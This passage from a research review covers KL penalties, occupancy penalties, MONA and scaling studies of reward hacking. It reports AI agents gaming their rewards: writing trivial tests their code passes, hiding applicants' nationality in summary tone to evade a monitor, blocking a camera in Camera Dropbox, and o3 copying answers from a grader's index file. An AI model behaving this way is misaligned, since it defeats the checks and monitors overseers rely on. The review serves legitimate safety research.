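The model also supports the case for KL, provided the limit is on the total. If developers allow 1 nat for the whole task, no policy can open the door more than about 36% of the time, however long the task or the horizon, though that is still 36 times the reference rate. A limit of 0.01 nats on the per-step average, by contrast, lets a policy open the door every time if the task has at least 461 steps.

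### Counting time instead of actions

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, proposes to compare where policies spend their time instead of how they choose actions. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. The paper uses a discounted version:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ sum over t of γᵗ · 1(state s and action a at step t) ],

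where γ is the discount factor and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A policy's average reward is the reward of each state and action, weighted by its occupancy.

In the undiscounted door model with 1,000 steps, the reference policy spends about 1% of its time with the door open, while the policy that always opens the door spends nearly all of its time with it open. The KL divergence between their occupancy measures is about 4.6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 99, and neither shrinks as the task gets longer.

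The paper's main theorem uses the chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy U and the true reward V over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and let σU and σV be their standard deviations there. The theorem requires r to be positive and covers every policy that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits. For such a policy,

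(gain in V)/σV ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in U)/σU − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

where the gains are changes in average reward relative to the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

The proof expresses both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance under the reference policy is 1 − r². A change in occupancy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) of the proxy's gain, and any further gain must come from the true reward.

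For example, suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25. The unexplained part of the proxy can contribute at most 0.3 standard deviations to its rise. If the proxy rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.2, the true reward may fall by up to 0.125. With this χ², the proxy can rise by at most 0.5. At r = 0.5, the unexplained part could contribute up to 0.43, so the true reward is guaranteed to improve only if the proxy rises by more than 0.43, which is close to the maximum.

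The guarantee depends on r, which a developer who cannot measure V cannot know exactly. The paper also proves that in some environments the right-hand side is never positive, even though some policy improves both rewards. A developer who insists on a guaranteed improvement must keep the reference policy there.

A second theorem concerns penalties on action distributions, the kind developers use for language models. The penalty can be any increasing function of the average divergence, measured by KL, chi-squared or any other f-divergence. For each such penalty, the researchers construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalized proxy score but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

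In their construction, a policy can leave one state for another but can never return. The true reward favours the first state and the proxy favours the second. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves with probability 0.01 per step and the harmful policy with probability 0.02. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.004 nats per step in the first state, yet that state's share of discounted time falls from about a half to about a third. If both probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, the divergence per step goes to zero but the loss of true reward does not.

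This theorem concerns the average divergence per step, so it is less damaging to KL than it first appears. In the construction with r = 0.5, the discounted total stays at about 0.03 nats as γ approaches 1. The discounted total of the action KL is also at least as large as the KL between the occupancy measures. This follows from the chain rule, the data-processing inequality, and the fact that averaging over time cannot increase KL. A developer who limits the total therefore also limits the occupancy KL.

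Total KL also counts changes that have no effect on the environment. Suppose an agent changes its wording slightly at each of 1,000 steps, at 0.036 nats per step, and the environment responds as before. The total KL is 36 nats, but the KL between the state-action occupancy measures is only 0.036 nats. A limit on total KL strict enough to stop an agent from drifting into bad states may also stop it from learning anything useful.

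### Penalties in simulated environments

*Correlated Proxies* compares the penalties in four simulated environments and in chatbot training. An agent's network gives its action probabilities directly but not its occupancy measure. The researchers therefore trained a second network to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from, and used its output to estimate the ratio of the policies' occupancy measures. They clipped this term because training without clipping ended in numerical errors.

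In the glucose environment, the agent sets insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. In the pandemic environment, the agent chooses the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides of some decisions. In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers where a slip road joins a motorway. The true reward is higher when the average journey time is shorter, while the proxy is average speed. In the fourth environment, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and standing in one square makes every plant look watered.

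The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure for a trained policy is the median of five runs at the penalty strength the researchers selected as best. The occupancy columns use states and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
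| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The glucose results are the clearest evidence against action KL. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose level can drift far outside the healthy range. None of the 14 action KL penalty strengths tested did better than the reference policy, because weak penalties allowed the exploit and strong ones prevented improvement. The occupancy chi-squared penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy's score and the −43.4 scored by an agent trained directly on the true reward.

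In this environment, however, the gain came almost entirely from measuring where the policy spends its time. Moving KL from actions to occupancy gave −48.9, while replacing KL with chi-squared on the actions gave −74.8, slightly worse than KL on actions. The choice of divergence did matter in the tomato environment, where chi-squared on occupancy did much better than KL on occupancy.

In the pandemic environment, action KL prevented the large loss but barely improved on the reference policy. The best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state occupancy alone. That is still far below the −2.65 that an agent reached by training on the true reward, so occupancy penalties prevented the exploit here but did not recover most of the possible gain.

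In the traffic environment, training with an action KL penalty beat the reference policy at every penalty strength from 0.00025 to 0.01, a 40-fold range. At 0.0001, the exploit returned and the score fell to −45.72. In the exploit, a car stops on the slip road and stays there, so the traffic on the motorway keeps its speed while the cars behind wait indefinitely. The penalty probably worked well because the reference policy, which imitates human driving, would drive on at the next opportunity. The stopped car must therefore depart from the reference policy again at every step, and the KL keeps growing. Leaving a door open adds no such KL, because the reference policy would leave it open too.

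The Traffic results also show that an occupancy penalty can do worse than action KL. When the researchers applied chi-squared to the occupancy of states alone, the result was −2.18, hardly better than the reference policy.

The experiments have two limitations as evidence about KL. The researchers compared penalty strengths by the true reward each one produced, which developers usually cannot measure outside a simulator. They also compared the best outcome under each penalty rather than the damage at equal KL, so the results show which penalty is more useful but not how much harm a given number of nats allows.

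The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that receives one prompt and writes one answer, because the prompts come from a fixed set and the model cannot influence which states it visits. Its occupancy measure can differ from the reference policy's only through its answers. The two KL penalties also coincide if each token counts as a separate action, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equality generally fails once the model uses tools or converses with someone whose replies vary, since different actions can then lead to the same state and the same action can lead to different states.

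The chatbot experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. On the larger model, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a penalty raised the median to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. KL was less reliable, however. When a separate language model compared each trained policy's answers with the reference policy's, all five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The median for KL was 51.5%, but one run had learned to exploit the proxy and won only 11.9%.

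### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

Occupancy penalties change what the optimizer is penalized for, but not its planning horizon. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon instead. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a long horizon causes exploits.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards at any later point in the episode. MONA strengthens an action only for what it earns at its own step:

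choose a to maximize r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second comes from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without observing its consequences. The agent can therefore still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as sensible. If an action helps only by setting up a later exploit, and the overseer doesn't see its value, training doesn't reinforce it.

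The method targets exploits that need at least two steps and does not prevent those that earn reward within one. In the door model, an overseer who knows the door leads to nothing of value would give no approval for opening it, so the agent would open it no more often than the reference policy does.

#### Writing one's own tests

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward depended on the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, with a small deduction for length.

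After about 500 training steps, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivial tests and wrong solutions that passed them. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, one agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later, the agents preferred tests that a constant answer could pass. MONA agents were trained with the same rewards but did not learn to connect easy tests with easy code. Their measured reward was lower, but they did better on held-out tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

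#### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second setting, the same model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.4.

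MONA agents reached roughly that score. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, and the monitor almost never flagged them. The ordinary agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, scores fell sharply only for the ordinary agents.

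The revised paper adds a check on whether this exploit needs two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the ordinary agents, so the agents were mostly exploiting the model's existing tendency to follow a summary's tone. Later, the agents did much better than the copy because they had also learned to read their own hints.

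#### Blocking the camera

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so the second box adds far more than the few extra moves subtract. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

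Here the researchers varied the horizon from one step to the full 50, keeping the rewards the same. They computed the approval from each action's value under a policy that behaves as intended, and added random noise to imitate a poor overseer. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent completed the task properly. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could use a longer horizon before the exploit appeared.

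Another run started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced this exploit with the intended behaviour. In this run, the short horizon did more than keep the agent from ever trying the exploit.

A longer horizon does not always lead to worse behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble on the first step of an exploit if that step is rewarded immediately. The researchers expected a long horizon to produce collusion in a trial with two agents bidding in repeated auctions. The agents had an incentive to collude and tried several ways of doing so, but training did not find a stable one, and they ended up bidding much as they did under MONA.

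### Whether KL was held constant

The MONA experiments do not establish that a longer horizon does more damage at the same KL. Farquhar and colleagues neither report KL figures nor compare the two methods at equal KL. The ordinary agents may have moved further from the starting model than the MONA agents did, in which case a KL chart might have given some warning. In the door model, the far-sighted optimizer does end up with a higher KL than the short-sighted one when both face the same fixed penalty per nat. To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to train both kinds of agent to the same total KL and then compare the true reward.

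In the main Camera Dropbox experiment, the algorithm computes the best action for every state from scratch, so there is no reference policy from which to measure KL divergence. The run that began with a camera-blocking policy does have a natural reference, which is that starting policy. A KL penalty would have worked against the improvement in that run, because the intended behaviour was far from the starting point.

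Farquhar and colleagues do argue against KL on general grounds. Besides the familiar point that distance does not measure danger, they note that KL has no direct connection to how hard a policy is to supervise or how surprising it is. They add that developers cannot easily choose the strength of a KL penalty when they cannot detect the exploit. The tests are consistent with this argument but were not designed to evaluate it.

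A long horizon is only part of the explanation for these results. The starting model also affected them, which is a reason to pay attention to the reference policy. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward instead of a penalty. The ordinary agents still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that training built on what it tended to try.

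### The cost of a short horizon

MONA limits optimization to one step, so the agent's incentives about later steps depend on how the overseer grants approval. If approval depends on what happens after an action, the incentive to set up later rewards can return. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by letting an untrained copy of the model finish each task and using the outcome as approval. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality without being told to. Optimization still covered only one step, but the approval for that step now reflected the later reward.

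An agent that learns only plans its overseer can appreciate will also miss good plans that the overseer can't. The MONA paper's example is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. For this reason, the paper does not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and presents it as preparation for much more capable ones.

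The method loses more or less capability depending on the quality of the approval. The paper proves that MONA finds the best policy for the specified reward if the approval correctly predicts future reward under that policy. If the approval instead predicts future reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert by that reward. Both results assume perfect optimization and exact predictions, but no real overseer can predict future reward exactly.

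*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the approval comes from a trained model. It starts from the data that the MONA researchers released from their PPO runs. By the end of ordinary training in those runs, the agent exploits the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaves as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, these figures are 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath read the figures from the released files and did not repeat the full training, so they confirm what the original runs contained but are not an independent replication.

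For the new experiments, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the exploit. He used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run with this kind of approval, the agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

That drop from 99.9% is too uncertain to treat as the performance lost by using learned approval. The new runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have recovered the lost performance or brought the exploit back. The absence of exploits is equally hard to interpret, because blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, and this agent could rarely push in even one. Heath also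 suggests that the classifiers' signal may have been too weak for the agent to learn any behavior, good or bad.

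## Experiments that vary how hard the optimizer searches

The agent in Heath's best run may have avoided the exploit only because it lacked the skill to use it, and that kind of safety may not last as an agent improves.

### Allowed policies and found policies

A KL limit determines which policies an optimizer may reach, but a weak search can miss an exploit that the limit permits. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion. A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to use it about half the time, but a training run that draws 500,000 responses from something close to the reference policy has only a 0.05% chance of producing it at least once. An optimizer that could read the scoring program might find it immediately under the same budget.

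A direct test of the claim would give weak and strong optimizers the same proxy, reference policy and total KL, and then compare the true objective. Studies that measure KL without fixing it can still show whether harm to the true objective increases with KL. If a study ignores KL, its results cannot show whether a stronger optimizer did more harm because it searched better or because it moved further from the reference policy.

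One objection to giving search so much weight is that the penalized objective has only one exact solution for a given reference policy, proxy and penalty. Every optimizer that reaches it ends with the same policy, so search should matter most for optimizers that stop far from it.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured how far real training strays from the exact solution. When a checker only accepts or rejects answers, the exact solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same as under the reference policy. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

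Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and averaged 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one, with wide variation between runs. With plain gradient descent, the shares were 5.1% and 100%, respectively. When the problems shared a wrong answer, tripling Adam's learning rate increased the rise from 3 percentage points to 60. The problems influence one another because they share the network's weights. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the result.

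These runs had no KL penalty, so any policy that gave only accepted answers earned full reward, and which of these policies training reached depended on the path it took. The results with a penalty supported the objection. With a coefficient of 0.3 and a different wrong answer for each problem, the share of wrong answers returned to its starting value. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty also undid a useful departure from the exact solution. The experiment varied the strength of the KL penalty but did not compare the training algorithms at equal KL.

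Ackermann and colleagues found another case in which the training procedure affects the true reward. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, k rounds with penalty β lead to the same policy as one round with penalty β/k, since each round multiplies the odds by the same exponential factor. In the experiments, the two procedures gave matching proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The comparison matches the procedures by their theoretical end point rather than by the KL they reached.

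### A robot controller that searches harder

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, varied search strength in simulated robots. At each step, their controller takes a plan from a policy trained to imitate example behaviour and adds random noise to make 256 variants, each 20 steps long. It simulates the variants with the true simulator, so it makes no physics errors. A reward model trained on preferences between pairs of clips scores the variants, and the robot executes the first action of their weighted average.

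The weights are proportional to exp(score/λ), which is the exact solution again with λ in place of β, computed over 256 plans. Lowering λ makes the optimizer search harder and also raises the KL between the weights and equal weights, so the study measures KL but does not hold it fixed. The table gives the true return.

| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search on the true reward |
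|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs of hard search, although the reward model agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back for testing. The person who labelled the clips could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart, and a planner choosing among small variations of one plan depends on ranking such close pairs correctly. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. On a window-opening task, however, harder search raised the true return with every number of labels.

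#### A bound on the gain

Bakshi and Bose ask how much a planner can be sure of gaining. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the 256 plans, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the weights from equal weights. Then

|true gain − estimated gain| ≤ σ·√χ².

The proof uses the same step as the theorem in *Correlated Proxies*, applied to the weights on the plans. An error that all the plans share does no harm because it doesn't change their order. The guaranteed gain is the estimated gain minus σ·√χ².

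For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Choosing at random among the best quarter of the plans gives an estimated gain of 1.27 with √χ² = 1.73, so the true gain is at least 0.4. Choosing the single best of 256 plans gives an estimated gain of about 2.8, but √χ² is about 16, so the lower bound on the true gain falls to about −5. With 10,000 plans, the estimated gain rises only to about 3.9 while √χ² reaches 100, and the lower bound is about −46. Between 256 and 10,000 plans, the KL from equal weights grows much more slowly than √χ², from 5.5 to 9.2 nats.

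These are worst cases, in which as much of the error as possible affects the chosen plan. As the number of plans grows, the true return does not necessarily drop, but the minimum return that can be guaranteed does.

The bound also gives a threshold for not searching at all. The estimated gain cannot exceed √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores. Once σ is as large as that standard deviation, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and weighting all plans equally is safest. With suitable scaling, this happens when the scores have no positive correlation with the true returns of the planner's proposals. Accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal this correlation. The drawer model trained on 500 labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true return across the proposals was only 0.07.

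Below the threshold, weights that rise linearly with the score, and are zero for plans below a cut-off, give the best guarantee. Bakshi and Bose built a controller on this rule and estimated σ from 100 pairs of proposals ranked by true return. It succeeded in all 50 runs of each drawer and plate setting in the table, with average returns of 840, 852 and 959. With the human labels, it did not search. The controller was conservative, so it missed some of the available gain on the window task. For a deployed robot, a person would have to rank the pairs, and might make the same mistakes as the reward model.

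#### How well KL predicted the result

Some of the evidence from this study favours KL. Within each task, a curve of the form a·d − b·d², where d = √KL, explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the change in true return. Gao and colleagues had found the same form for best-of-n. Two selection rules, exponential and straight-line weights, also gave similar returns at equal KL.

But each task needed its own curve. The drawer and plate tasks lost return from the start, the running and hopping robots gained return and then lost it, and the window task gained return throughout. For small moves, theory predicts a gain of √2·ρ·s·d, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true returns across the proposals and s is the standard deviation of the true returns. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured one in 11 of 13 settings. So the researchers could predict the outcome well from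 KL once they knew how good the reward model was on these particular plans.

The study also tests a different planner, which repeatedly draws new plans around the best ones found so far. It was the strongest planner when given the true reward. Given the learned reward, it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded, compared with 436 for hard search with exponential weights. This result fits the claim that better search does more damage, but the analysis by distance covers only the weighting rules, so this planner may have scored lower just because it moved further.

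### The number of samples at which selection starts to hurt

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n raises both the proxy score and the KL. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score and KL keep rising. The true reward may instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

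A softer version of best-of-n chooses among n samples with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). Its threshold is the value of λ at which the covariance between proxy rank and true reward among the selected responses reaches zero. Above that value, the responses that selection favours most have lower true reward on average. Bakshi and Bose derive the same condition for their planner.

Suppose a response's true value equals its proxy percentile, except that the top one in 1,000 responses are worthless exploits. The expected true value of best-of-n then peaks at about n = 31, where the KL divergence is 2.5 nats and best-of-n returns an exploit 3% of the time. A policy that used the same 2.5 nats only to make exploits more common could produce them 46% of the time. The KL limit allows both policies, but best-of-n finds only the milder one because it doesn't target exploits. The best n is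 roughly 1/√p, where p is the share of exploits, so when exploits are rarer, n can be larger before more sampling lowers the expected true value.

The paper tested the idea on 60,000 responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote to one summarization prompt, reversing the relation between proxy and true reward for only the highest-scoring responses. Even when the reversal affected just the top 5%, soft selection with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In a second experiment, which used small reward models trained on noisy labels, some proxies were misleading from the start. For those, the best choice was not to select at all. Finding the threshold requires some measurements of the true reward. Neither experiment held KL fixed, because changing n or λ changes it.

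### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi applies the distinction between the behaviour a method can produce and the behaviour its search finds to training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. If one method can produce every policy that another can, the largest possible overestimate of quality under the first is at least as large as under the second. A search through the larger set of policies may still miss an exploit that a prompt optimizer finds quickly.

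An exact example with five outputs illustrates this. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the commonest one.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The largest possible overestimate is 0.9 under either proxy. To reach it under proxy A, a policy must always give output e, which requires a KL of 5.3 nats. Under proxy B, the policy must always give output a, which requires only 0.69 nats.

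The example models weight training as the exact solution at increasing strength, and prompting as a family of policies that can shift probability in only one fixed direction. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, weight training reached 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 at its strongest setting. Best-of-n peaked at 0.68 and approached 0.10 as n grew. Prompting ended at 0.60 because it could not concentrate probability on output e. Under proxy B, the same restriction did not protect prompting, which fell to 0.04.

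These end points have different KLs, but the table allows a comparison at equal KL. The strongest weight training under proxy A has a KL of 2.66 nats. An optimizer that reached the same KL without discovering output e would have a true reward of 0.48 instead of 0.40, so weaker search does less damage here. At the 1.22 nats of the prompting result under proxy A, weight training has a true reward of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for prompting. Under proxy B, at 0.44 nats, weight training has 0.12 and prompting has 0.04. In these two cases the more flexible optimizer also has the higher proxy score. Limiting search protects the true objective when it keeps the optimizer from finding the exploit, but it can harm that objective when it keeps the optimizer from finding better ways to get the same proxy score.

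Wahi's example involves no language model, and real prompts do not shift probabilities in one fixed direction, but it does raise a practical problem with combining methods. If a developer rewrites a prompt and then applies best-of-n, the usual KL formula bounds the distance from the model with the new prompt, not from the model with the original one. The bound therefore leaves out the effect of the rewrite, though even a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal.

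### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of capability and proxy failure, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and varied the size of the agents' networks. In some environments they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. Five of the nine proxies lowered true reward, and for four of them the drop came suddenly as the networks grew.

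One sudden failure was the traffic exploit that *Correlated Proxies* later studied. Small networks let the car join the motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before signs of infection were visible. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but it caused political damage that the proxy did not measure. But in a flying game whose proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points.

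The training runs did not use KL, but Pan and colleagues tested whether distance from a trusted policy could reveal a bad one. One detector averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, between the two policies' action probabilities. It scored between 75% and 89% on three traffic tasks, where guessing would score 50%, but only 53% on the slip-road exploit and 45% on the pandemic task. A detector that used the range of distances within an episode scored 88% on the pandemic task. Averaging may have hidden a few large departures there, though the range did worse than the average on other tasks.

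Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a similar threshold in language models. They trained models to solve programming problems, using a test program with three known loopholes. For example, a model could return an object that compares as equal to anything. After the same amount of training, the share of solutions that passed this program but failed a complete set of tests was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. They also asked each model whether solutions were correct, whether a limited test would accept them, and how it might exploit that test. The 1.5B model showed all three kinds of understanding on 10% of a set of exploits, compared with 62% for the 7B model and 78% for the 14B model.

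The difference between the 7B and 14B results may partly reflect instruction tuning rather than size, since the 7B figures appear to come from a base model and the 14B figures from an instruction-tuned one. Beigi and colleagues do not report KL, so we can't rule out that the larger models also moved further from their starting points.

Another of their experiments varies what a model has learned while keeping its size the same. They took a 14B model that exploited the tests in 40% of its solutions and trained it on the complete tests, which reduced the rate to 3%. When they restored the faulty tests, the rate reached 25% within 22 training steps, compared with 164 for the original model. The exploitation returned faster because the retrained model retained what it had learned about the loopholes. A low rate of exploitation at the start of training therefore poorly predicts how quickly exploitation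 will spread.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of model size. They trained models to answer questions about images or refuse unsafe requests, using a reward that depended mainly on whether the model refused. A much larger model judged the results, classing 42.6% of responses from a 2B model as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% from a 32B model. But it still judged 54.9% of the 32B model's responses to be worse than those from before reinforcement learning.

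The results may disagree because some exploits are harder to find than others. Fooling a test program takes programming skill, which small models lack, while any model can refuse too often. If so, larger models would hack more only where size helps them find an exploit, and elsewhere size may help them do the task properly. Neither group tested this explanation. Gao and colleagues, who did record KL, saw almost no difference between their two policy sizes.

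Yao and colleagues also compared three reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, on a deliberately extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted 1 point for most other responses. The table shows the share of responses classed as hacking.

| Algorithm | 2B to 8B models |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at every size |
| RLOO | 67–68% at every size |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

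DAPO was about as vulnerable as RLOO at 2B and the least vulnerable of the three algorithms at 8B. All the runs used a KL coefficient of 0.04. With that coefficient, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the refusal sentence against most other responses by exp(150), and would give practically no other answer. The penalty therefore did little to determine where training stopped. At 2B, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so the algorithms may have reached different KLs. Runs with the same coefficient can differ in KL, and Yao and colleagues do not report the KL of each run.

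### Matching the distance

*CriticHack* (2026) comes closer to holding KL fixed. It trains robot policies on several visual rewards and adjusts the learning rate to target the same KL in every update. It then measures how far each final policy has moved from the initial one. The robot chooses each action through five random steps. The KL of a decision is the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' average steps, divided by twice the variance.

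Policies trained on different rewards ended at similar distances from the reference, and the small differences in distance did not explain the differences in outcome. This is direct evidence that policies about equally far from the reference can perform quite differently. But *CriticHack* varied the reward in this comparison, not the strength of the search, so it leaves open whether a stronger optimizer does more damage at the same KL.

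## Tests of AI agents that use tools

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read and write files, and work on a task over many steps. If the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on search capability and planning horizon, agents built on more capable models should exploit flawed tests more often, and long tasks should produce more exploits than short ones. Seven studies from 2026 provide evidence on these predictions. They report rates of behaviour but not KL divergence from a reference policy. Many of the models are available only through their developers' online services, so outside researchers cannot compare a model's output probabilities with those of the version before reinforcement learning. The studies can therefore show which factors exploitation varies with, but not that KL fails to track it.

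### Models with more reinforcement learning

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of task: processing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Every task has an honest solution, but the agent can also take shortcuts, as in many public benchmarks. In one task, an agent has to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found an index file belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. A program flagged exploits by applying fixed rules to a log of commands and file accesses. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

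The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the closest these studies come to a controlled test of training pressure. The two models share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited the set-up in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four kinds of task.

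The two models differ in all their training after the initial stage, as Thaman acknowledges, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning. The example answers V3 was trained on may have taught it to avoid shortcuts, which could explain some of the gap. R1-Zero's reference policy would be the base model from which both started, not V3, so measuring the KL between the two models would not give the quantity that a KL penalty limits.

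*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open-weight models. Developers made the second model in each pair by training the first one further, partly with reinforcement learning. The paper tests the models in eight settings, each with its own rule for counting exploits. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and a loose automatic check accepts an invented summary.

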